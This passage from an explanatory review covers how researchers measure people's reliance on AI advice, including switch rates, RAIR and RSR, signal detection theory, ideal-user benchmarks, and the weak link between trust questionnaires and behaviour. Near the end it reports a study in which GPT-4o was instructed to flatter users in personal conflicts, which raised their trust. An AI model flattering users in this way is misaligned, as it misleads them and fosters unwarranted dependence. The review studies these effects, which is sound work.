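| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 80/100 = 80% | 8 |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 10/30 = 33% | 8 |
| Over-reliance | switches from a right answer to wrong advice ÷ initial disagreements | 2/30 = 7% | 13 |
| Under-reliance | wrong final decisions despite right advice ÷ initial disagreements | 12/30 = 40% | 8 |
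| RAIR | switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 8/20 = 40% | 10 |
| RSR | right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 8/10 = 80% | 9 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct final decision. Ruth's is 16 out of 30, or 53%. Over all 100 cases, the chatbot's advice raised her accuracy from 70% to 76%, but she would have reached 80% by accepting all of its advice.

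On these figures, Ruth's main problem is under-reliance. But other researchers use the same names for different fractions. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, defines over-reliance as the share of wrong advice after which the final decision is wrong, whatever the person thought at first. By this definition, Ruth's over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, because the 12 include the ten mistakes she had already made herself. Her under-reliance, which Johnson divides by all cases of correct advice, falls to 12 out of 80, or 15%. So two researchers could use the same data and disagree about whether Ruth should listen to the chatbot more or less. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a published over-reliance rate.

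### Agreement without influence

Ruth had already chosen the chatbot's answer in 70 of the 100 cases before she saw its advice, so her agreement rate of 80% doesn't show that she usually follows the chatbot.

This overlap grows as the person and the AI system become more accurate. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, even if the doctor never sees the system's answers.

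The agreement rate also doesn't measure how good the decisions are. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times. Someone who accepts seven of the ten recommendations has an agreement rate of 70%. They get all ten decisions right if they accept the seven correct recommendations and override the three wrong ones, but only four right if they accept all three wrong ones and override three correct ones.

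Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless prefer to study people who see the advice from the start. Many real decisions don't include a separate first answer, and people who have committed to one may be reluctant to abandon it. Von Felten and colleagues also noticed during their study that repeated contact with the AI could influence participants' first answers about the next patient.

### What the 22 studies did

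Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 papers, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty used a task with two or more steps. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decisions, although that accuracy depends on how good the AI is as well as on how people use it.

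More studies measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8). Reporting over-reliance alone is a problem because a person who rejects every piece of advice gets a perfect score on that measure.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers. They are suitable for studying how the general public relies on AI, but less suitable for studying specialists such as surgeons. Seven studies used a simulated AI, which let researchers set exactly how often the advice was wrong, but scripted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a real system makes. The review included only studies with a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, so its counts don't show how many researchers use trust questionnaires instead.

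### Discrimination and acceptance tendency

RAIR and RSR often move in opposite directions. If Ruth becomes more willing to change her mind, her RAIR will rise and her RSR will fall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, separates a change in how willing she is to change her mind from a change in how well she judges when to do so.

The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes the person as more or less plausible. Correct advice seems more plausible on average, but some wrong advice seems plausible too. The person accepts whatever exceeds a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of correct and wrong advice. The position of the threshold, written c, represents the person's acceptance tendency. Researchers estimate both from two acceptance rates among the cases of initial disagreement:

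H = share of correct advice that the person accepts (the same as RAIR)

F = share of wrong advice that the person accepts (the same as 1 − RSR)

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts correct and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means they are reluctant to accept advice, and a negative c means they accept it readily.

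Ruth could make more accurate decisions without getting better at telling good advice from bad. She accepts 40% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives her a discrimination (d′) of 0.59 and a threshold (c) of 0.55. Suppose she lowers her threshold until she accepts 70% of correct advice. If her discrimination stays the same, she will also accept 47% of wrong advice. Her RSR, the share of wrong advice she rejects, drops from 80% to 53%, but her final accuracy rises from 76% to about 79% because the chatbot is right in two thirds of their disagreements.

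The formulas also change how some published results should be interpreted. In Schemmer's experiment, participants who saw no explanations had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But the same participants had a RAIR of only 30%. They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong, accepting 30% of correct advice and 28% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.04.

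Johnson's 52 participants, by contrast, tended to accept advice. They diagnosed an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks, and for one group Johnson described the disease as life-threatening and promised a larger bonus. In this high-stakes group the median RAIR was 0.67 and the median RSR 0.33, so a typical participant accepted about two thirds of the correct advice and about two thirds of the wrong advice. Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI, since participants gave their first answers in a separate round and may have judged the same picture differently the second time. Still, participants in both experiments had trouble telling correct advice from wrong, although those in one seem too sceptical and those in the other too compliant.

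Explanations of the AI's advice can also shift the threshold. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they increased how often people followed right and wrong advice by similar amounts, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations gave a higher RAIR than feature-based ones, and a lower RSR than no explanation. Schemmer's results are a little more encouraging. Explanations raised RAIR from 30% to 39% while RSR hardly changed, which moves d′ from 0.04 to about 0.23, though that is still poor.

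Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection theory to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the risk that an offender will be rearrested. In six datasets, the same people decided with and without advice, so the researchers could see who switched. In the other four, separate groups decided with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate acceptance of the advice from the difference between the groups.

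People and AI disagreed at first in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, and when it was wrong, they rejected it 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also accept too little advice. Which problem matters more depends on the task. For fake hotel reviews, where the AI was 87% accurate and people were close to guessing, accepting more advice would alone have helped considerably. For the sentiment of book reviews, where both were right more than 80% of the time, people would have needed to be much better at telling right advice from wrong.

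The study mainly tested an alternative to giving advice, in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie if they disagree. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.48, compared with 0.43 for people who received advice. So the gain seems to come mostly from siding more often with an AI that was right in 77% of cases, and much less from spotting its errors.

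Signal detection theory works badly for individuals who have faced only a few disagreements. Someone who accepted all four pieces of correct advice has a hit rate (H) of 1, which makes z(H) infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rates or pool data from several people.

### When a sensible decision counts as a mistake

All of these measures judge a decision by its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023) think this is the wrong standard. In *In Search of Verifiability*, they imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical advice from an AI system. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By these measures, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied appropriately once and over-relied once, although the officer could not have told the two cases apart.

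Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance and propose strategy-graded reliance instead. By their definition, a person relies appropriately if they accept the AI's advice when the AI can be expected to outperform them and reject it otherwise.

Luck evens out over many cases for accuracy, but not for RSR. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept them all. This produces a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, however many cases the researcher collects. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors are random, people should follow whichever party is better on average, and they intend their measures for systems with at least some recognisable errors.

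The alternative standard is harder to apply, because the expected performance depends on what the person knows. Perhaps Ruth should follow the chatbot if she knows only its general record, but perhaps not if she also knows that it does badly on patients with recent surgery and she has just had an operation. A researcher has to decide which of these facts Ruth should be expected to take into account.

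### Comparing people with an ideal user

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define appropriate reliance precisely using an ideal user who has the same information as the participant. This user sees the case, the participant's first answer and the AI's advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right given all of that, and chooses the better one.

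Suppose Ruth's 30 disagreements with the chatbot fall into two kinds that a careful reader could tell apart. In 20 cases the patient has ordinary symptoms, and the chatbot is right in 17 of them. In the other ten the patient has an unusual medical history, and the chatbot is right in only three. Counting one point for each right decision, the framework needs four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. For Ruth this is 80, from always following it.
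- The benchmark is the ideal user's score. They follow the chatbot on ordinary symptoms and Ruth on unusual histories, and score 60 + 17 + 7 = 84.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did. Ruth followed it in ten disagreements. The best anyone could do with ten is to spend them all on ordinary symptoms, which gives an expected score of 77.
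- The participant's own score is 76.

Guo and colleagues split the gap between the ideal user and the participant into two losses, and divide each by the most that combining human and AI could add to the baseline:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (84 − 77) ÷ 4 = 1.75

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − own score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (77 − 76) ÷ 4 = 0.25

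So seven of the eight points Ruth loses come from following the chatbot too rarely, and one comes from following it in the wrong cases. Training her to spot its errors would help little unless it also persuaded her to accept more of its advice.

Real participants can have the opposite problem. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led to over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but nearly all of their shortfall in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal user could barely improve on accepting all its advice, so no explanation could have made human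 judgement add much.

The ideal user's performance is hard to estimate from data when each case is a different text, because there are no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues' main analysis therefore assumes the ideal user knew the outcomes in the data, which sets the benchmark too high. They also ran a version that groups similar cases together, which sets the benchmark too low, and reached the same conclusions.

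### Stakes, effort and questions without a right answer

RAIR and RSR treat all errors alike, although missing a clot is far worse than sending a patient with a strain to a clinic. Suppose a missed clot is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Ruth plans to see a doctor, and the chatbot tells her, with a 95% chance of being right, that she has a strain. If she accepts the advice, her expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. If she goes anyway, it is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. She should therefore go, even though the advice is very probably correct, and in 19 out of 20 such cases this will lower her RAIR. With the framework of Guo and colleagues, researchers can score decisions by the harm they cause instead of giving one point for each right answer, but they still have to decide how bad each error is.

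Stakes can also change the behaviour itself. Johnson expected people to scrutinise the AI more when an error seemed dangerous. The high-stakes group took longer over its decisions with AI support, but made more wrong diagnoses after wrong advice. Measurements from a low-stakes task may therefore not apply to a high-stakes one.

Checking advice takes time and effort, which none of the formulas include. Fok and Weld point out that how much it takes varies greatly between tasks. If an AI system draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check it in seconds. If it predicts that a defendant will reoffend and highlights the person's age, checking is nearly as hard as making the prediction unaided. Someone who accepts a usually reliable tool's suggestion on a trivial matter, and is occasionally wrong, may be making good use of their time. The formulas would still count this as over-reliance, just as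 they would for a doctor who signs off on a scan without looking at it.

Finally, some questions have no agreed right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, notes that this is often true of personal and moral advice. If Ruth asks whether to move back in with her mother, a researcher can record whether she follows the chatbot's advice but can't classify the result as appropriate reliance or over-reliance. Medical answers can also be hard to classify, because one reply may contain many claims. A chatbot's reply about her leg may contain ten, nine of them correct, and she may act on only three. To apply the eight-case table, the researcher would have to judge each claim separately and find out what Ruth thought about it beforehand.

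## Do people who report more trust rely on AI more?

The weaker claim for trust questionnaires is that people with higher scores rely on a system more, whether or not the system is right. Researchers tested this on older kinds of automation long before they tested it on chatbots. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the results and found a low average correlation across people between trust and dependence, their word for reliance, so people who trusted a system more did not necessarily rely on it more.

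Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives the figures from an earlier version of the review. That version covered 14 articles, and the average correlation was 0.15 (0.13 in the chapter's discussion). The 25 individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The 0.71 came from an experiment with six people, and another six-person experiment in the same article gave −0.16. The two largest samples, of 360 people each, gave 0.30 and 0.09. One article reported a significant correlation but left out the figure for a non-significant one. If other researchers also left out non-significant correlations, the real average is lower.

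Trust and reliance move together when a system's reliability changes. In experiments that varied how often the automation was right, Patton and Wickens found that both rose with reliability, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. A company that improves its product and sees trust scores rise should therefore expect a smaller increase in how much people rely on it.

Trust may have more to do with how closely people watch a system. In the studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from two articles with 41 participants in total.

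### Experiments with AI advice

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office. The 298 people who completed the study each saw the records of 15 students and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student, and 11 of its 15 predictions were correct. Some participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, while 146 did the two-step task. Participants found out how well they had done only at the end, after filling in a trust questionnaire.

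People who reported more trust tended to agree with the AI more often (correlation 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35). Among the 146 people in the two-step task, those who reported more trust also tended to switch to the AI's answer more often after disagreeing with it (correlation 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.39). Agreement and switching correlated at 0.70, partly because both were measured from the same decisions.

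The two-step task also increased over-reliance, although earlier researchers had proposed it as a way to make people more careful. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high as when people saw the prediction straight away. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. The procedure had no overall effect on trust scores, so a company that compared the two designs by questionnaire alone could have missed the difference in behaviour.

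Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, tested a questionnaire designed specifically for AI health advice. They gave each of 385 people in the UK a description of a patient and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait for the problem to pass. Participants then read advice from a language model, chose again, and filled in several questionnaires. For 239 of them, the advice matched their first choice, so they had nothing to switch to. Among the other 146, the trust items of TAIGHA correlated at 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.24 for the Jian scale, which mixes items about competence and honesty, and 0.07 for a questionnaire on people's general propensity to trust technology.

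In both experiments, people answered the trust questions after making their decisions. Someone who has just changed their mind on a chatbot's advice has a reason to say they trust it, because otherwise the change looks foolish. This could make the correlations too high.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, found "notably low" correlations between trust and reliance. Their 149 participants judged abstract patterns with help from an AI system in two blocks of trials. Some answered a trust questionnaire before the first block and others before the second, and the questionnaire was either short or long. The researchers wanted to know whether answering questions about trust changes what people do next. They found no sign that it did, which is encouraging for studies that measure both trust and reliance.

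Participants instead relied on the AI about as much as its stated reliability warranted, which may also help explain the low correlations. If people are told how often a system is right and most of them act on that number, they will behave similarly however much they trust it.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, reports a higher correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's recommendations, but it also reports negative correlations within each of three groups that saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Both can be true if the groups differed greatly in average trust and reliance. But by a rough calculation, differences between the groups would have to account for more than half of the variation in both measures, which is a lot for a change of explanation. A sign error seems at least as likely, so the 0.425 is weak evidence.

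### What a correlation of 0.25 or 0.35 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.25 means they share about 6% of their variance, and 0.35 means about 12%.

| Study | People | Measure of trust | Behaviour | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patton | 14 articles | Various | Use or agreement | 0.15 | 2% |
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 | Human-Computer Trust scale | Agreement | 0.25 | 6% |
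| Spillner and colleagues | 146 | Human-Computer Trust scale | Switching | 0.25 | 6% |
| Kopka and colleagues | 146 | TAIGHA, trust items | Switching | 0.35 | 12% |
| Kopka and colleagues | 146 | TAIGHA, distrust items | Switching | −0.19 | 4% |
| Kopka and colleagues | 146 | Jian scale | Switching | 0.24 | 6% |
| Kopka and colleagues | 146 | Propensity to trust technology | Switching | 0.07 | 0.5% |

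Shared variance can make a real effect seem negligible, but Spillner's averages and standard deviations let us express the effect as rates of agreement with the AI. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above the average (3.85 out of 5) would be expected to agree with the AI about 76% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below (2.59) about 70% of the time. Over 15 students, that is a difference of about one decision.

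If someone has above-average trust, we might guess that they also rely on the AI more than average. Assuming both measures follow a bell curve, this guess would be right about 58% of the time with a correlation of 0.25 and about 61% of the time with a correlation of 0.35, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That accuracy is of little use for deciding which employee needs training, but the correlation may still be useful for predicting averages across thousands of users.

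### Trusted advice and unchanged donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

People rated the AI advisors much more trustworthy than the human ones (5.64 against 4.35 out of 7). But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without any advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

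The experiment isn't a good test of whether trust affects behaviour. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so people who followed either would have chosen similar amounts. The AI also endorsed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. When an advisor agrees with a participant's plan, even complete trust in the advisor wouldn't change what the participant does.

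The study also asked participants how much the advice had changed their minds. Among those who talked to the AI, the answers correlated at only 0.17 with their ratings of its trustworthiness. Both measures are self-reports, so one might have expected them to correlate more strongly than a questionnaire and a donation would.

### The case for the questionnaires

One good explanation that defenders of trust questionnaires give for these low correlations is that general attitudes predict particular acts poorly. We can better predict whether Ruth will go for a run tomorrow by asking how she feels about running tomorrow than by asking whether she likes exercise. Similarly, her general trust in technology may be a poor predictor of whether she will follow one piece of advice about her calf.

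Kopka and colleagues' results fit this argument, since the correlation rises from 0.07 for technology in general to 0.24 for a particular system and 0.35 for a particular piece of advice. The gap between 0.07 and 0.35 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the Jian scale and TAIGHA is less certain, because a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time even if the two scales predicted switching equally well. This estimate assumes that the scales correlate as closely in this group of 146 as in the full sample.

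Other studies also suggest that general trust predicts reliance poorly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which people's propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, general trust in AI was modestly associated with intended reliance (standardised coefficient of 0.23). The coefficient fell to 0.05 after the analysis accounted for people's judgements of the advice itself.

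However, a questionnaire can be so specific that it almost measures reliance itself. The TAIGHA items include "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", which participants rated just after deciding whether to rely on it. This should predict reliance better than a question about whether the system "behaves in an underhanded manner".

Noise in the behaviour is another reason to expect low correlations. Kopka and colleagues recorded one yes-or-no choice per person, which is weak evidence of how much that person relies on AI. Someone might follow a chatbot's advice to see a doctor because the clinic is open, or ignore it because their flight leaves in an hour. A yes-or-no outcome also limits the correlation. Even if everyone with above-average trust switched and nobody else did, the correlation would be about 0.80 instead of 1.

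Finally, correlations are weaker when people's scores differ little. In the Spillner study, everyone saw the same AI make the same 15 predictions, and about two thirds of people would be expected to score between 2.6 and 3.9 out of 5 for trust. With twice the spread in trust and everything else equal, a correlation of 0.25 would become about 0.46. The narrow spread is a fair criticism of the experiment, but a company's survey may have the same problem, because it usually covers people who already use the product, and those who trust it least may have left.

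### Correcting for unreliability

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate what a correlation would be if both measures were free of noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise. Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability, was 0.94 for the trust items of TAIGHA. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire alone therefore raises the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.36 (0.35 ÷ √0.94).

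The reliability of a single choice is harder to know because each participant made only one. If it is 0.5 and half of all choices are switches, a person facing two similar cases would make the same choice about 75% of the time. With a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.35 ÷ √(0.94 × 0.5) = 0.51. The table gives the corrected correlation for other reliabilities.

| Reliability of the choice | Corrected correlation | Shared variance |
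|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no noise) | 0.36 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 43% |

If trust and reliance really correlated at 1 and noise alone explained the gap, the reliability of the choice would have to be about 0.13. People would then be choosing almost at random, and there would be little reliance to predict.

The Spillner study can narrow this down a little because each participant made several choices. In the two-step task, people disagreed with the AI about six times on average and switched in 35% of those cases. If everyone had been equally willing to switch, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.19 in their switch rates, but the actual figure was 0.26. Chance may therefore account for a little over half of the variance (0.19² ÷ 0.26²), which would make the reliability of the switch rates about 0.46. If the questionnaire's reliability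 was 0.9, correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.25 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.46) = 0.39.

The agreement rate comes out much worse. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the actual one was 0.125, so most of the differences between people may have been due to chance. The same correction then raises the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.65, or to about 0.5 if some students' outcomes were much easier to predict than others'. Corrections this large depend too heavily on their assumptions to be taken literally, but they show the raw correlation is probably too low.

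The formula is also valid only if the noise in the two measures is unrelated, which may not be true here. A participant whose first guesses happened to match the AI's would have a high agreement rate by luck, and might also trust the AI more because it seemed to confirm their judgement. The same luck would then raise both scores, and the correction would exaggerate the link between them.

A corrected correlation between 0.4 and 0.6 seems reasonable for a questionnaire about the particular system or advice. This relationship is real, but it leaves roughly 65% to 85% of the differences in reliance unexplained. A company predicting how often someone will follow a chatbot over a year can use only part of the correction. It can correct for the noise in any single choice, because that averages out over many choices, but not for noise in the questionnaire, because it has only the noisy answers to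 predict from.

Some of the remaining gap must come from influences other than trust. Lee and See had already singled out self-confidence, and Patton found in her experiments that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

All these correlations compare different people, but many users of trust scores want to know whether a person who comes to trust the system more will also rely on it more.

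Suppose Ruth rates her trust in a chatbot at 3 out of 7 but follows 60% of its medical advice because she has nobody else to ask. Her sister, a surgeon, rates her trust at 5 and follows 10%. After an update, both raise their ratings by one point, and Ruth follows 70% of the advice while her sister follows 20%. A researcher comparing the sisters would conclude that people who trust the chatbot more rely on it less, although each sister relied on it more when her own trust rose.

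Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, separated the two kinds of difference. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, watched seven short videos and saw an AI system's answer to a question about each. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or hand the task over completely.

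When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). A participant whose average trust was one point higher than another's had about 80 times the odds, though the margin of error was even wider.

These associations are far stronger than those in the other experiments, probably largely because participants, like those of McGrath and colleagues, reported only what they intended to do, right after rating their trust. But participants still wanted to check the output in 37 of the 64 cases where they gave the top trust rating. They also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even at the same level of trust.

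Even if a person relies on an AI more when they report more trust in it, that doesn't show that trust causes reliance. If a chatbot starts making obvious mistakes, the mistakes may cause a user both to trust it less and to stop following it. The experiments in Patton and Wickens's review that varied reliability have the same ambiguity.

Reliance can change quickly when people see mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. Reliance started high and fell only when participants saw evidence that the chatbot was wrong. With feedback on the right answers, they came to follow a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. These results treat reliance itself as trust, so they can't show whether questionnaire scores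 would have changed in the same way. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, measured trust and reliance over repeated use and concludes that they are related but develop differently.

In an experiment with pilots, changes in trust did not predict changes in use. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators completed four sessions in a flight-task simulator, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. They filled in the Jian scale after each session, and the researchers recorded when they switched the automation on and how long they left it on. Neither their general propensity to trust automation nor their trust after a session predicted their use of it. They were more likely to switch it on for some tasks than for others,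 and more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. With only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. A simple correlation in a group that small has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, which is higher than any of the uncorrected correlations from the AI experiments.

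## Can a trust score tell good reliance from bad?

Even a trust score that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether the reliance was appropriate, because the score would rise with the amount of advice a person accepted, whether the advice was right or wrong. Better questionnaires might predict reliance more closely than current ones do, but they would have the same limitation.

### Three users of the same system

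In a hypothetical example, three people each disagree with an AI system about 100 yes-or-no cases. For each person, the AI is right in 70 cases and the person is right in the other 30.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 70) | 42 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| All advice accepted | 51 | 84 | 72 |
| Correct final decisions | 63 | 72 | 84 |
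| RAIR | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| RSR | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| Threshold for accepting advice (c) | 0.14 | −0.90 | −0.38 |

A trust score that perfectly predicted reliance would rank these users by how much advice they accept, with B first, then C, then A. A and B are about equally good at telling correct advice from wrong, but B accepts advice more readily. C is much better than either at telling correct advice from wrong, but would score lower than B because C accepts less advice. A company that used the score to find its best users would choose B, who makes 12 more mistakes than C.

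C could have this score while doing well or badly. Someone who accepts 72 pieces of advice could make 98 correct decisions, by accepting all 70 correct pieces and two wrong ones, or only 42, by accepting all 30 wrong pieces and 42 correct ones.

Across these three users, the amount of advice accepted still correlates with correct decisions, at 0.56, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements and accepting its advice usually helps. If the AI were right in only 30 of the 100 cases, and each user accepted the same shares of correct and wrong advice as before, A would make 67 correct decisions, B 48 and C 76. The perfect trust score would still rank B first, but B would now make the fewest correct decisions, and the correlation would be −0.85. Whether high trust goes with good decisions therefore depends on how often the AI is right, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

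### Trust when the advice gets worse

Trust scores showed much the same pattern in an experiment at Paderborn University. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort images in two sessions, in a laboratory or online. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

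Participants worked alone in the first session. In the second, they sorted 216 images with advice that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the advice so that they could control its accuracy. It was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks of 24, and 90% again for the last 72. Participants rated their trust and their distrust five times during the session, with one question for each.

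Peters and Scharlau applied signal detection theory to the images instead of the advice. Here, d′ measures how well someone tells types of images apart, such as real pictures from fake ones, and its change between sessions shows how much the advice helped or hurt. A person who relies on the AI appropriately should do better when the advice is right and about the same when it is wrong. The average d′ was 0.95 without advice, 2.46 with correct advice and 0.28 with wrong advice, so the participants' reliance on the AI was partly indiscriminate.

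Participants distinguished right advice from wrong to some extent. When the advice differed from their answer in the first session, they gave the AI's answer 74% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong. This looks far better than how people judging hotel reviews did in Schemmer's experiment, but some of this result may have nothing to do with the AI. People who see an image again, after more practice, will correct some of their earlier mistakes and repeat many of their correct answers, and both would look like good use of advice.

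Participants who reported more trust switched to the AI's answer more often (correlation 0.43), a closer link than in most experiments with AI advice. They also gained more from correct advice (0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). These two correlations are almost the same size, as one would expect if people with high and low trust differed mainly in their tendency to accept advice, like B and A. Trust correlated at −0.21 with overall performance in the second session, but the evidence for this link is weak, because the data were only about twice as likely with a link as without one.

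The paper contradicts itself about whether trust rose or fell when the advice got worse. The abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, but the results, discussion and conclusion report the opposite. In Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows*, Peters also says trust fell. The coefficient in the regression table is positive, which fits the abstract if higher numbers mean more trust. A fall seems more likely because the researchers base their discussion on it, but someone would have to reanalyse the data to be sure.

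On both accounts, trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved again, but performance did. d′ was about 2.0 before the bad phase, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. Someone who saw only the trust ratings from the start and end of the session would have thought something had changed, although the advice was as accurate as before and people were using it equally well.

### Telling people to be sceptical

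The Paderborn experiment also tested whether a warning helps. One group read that the AI generally performed well and that they should use its advice. The other group also read that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting them, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The warning made almost no difference. The sceptical group accepted 77% of the advice and the other group 78%. With the AI's help, d′ improved by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice, and any protection it gained against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from zero. The two groups' trust ratings didn't clearly differ either. A few sentences before a long task may be too weak an intervention.

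*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a somewhat better result. Its participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one kind of sample. People who had read about AI errors misclassified 32% of these samples, compared with 35% for people who hadn't. In a second phase the figures were 15% and 24%, so the warning seems to have had more effect later. But people who never had the AI's help misclassified only 4% and 6% of these samples in the two phases, so even the warned group did much worse than people working alone.

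### Flattery and trust

Trust can also rise because an AI system tells people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied its effects on people in personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had posted to an online forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that sided with either the poster or the readers.

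In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified for some participants and unjustified for others. The table shows how people who got flattering answers differed from those who got critical ones.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's performance | +6% | +8% |
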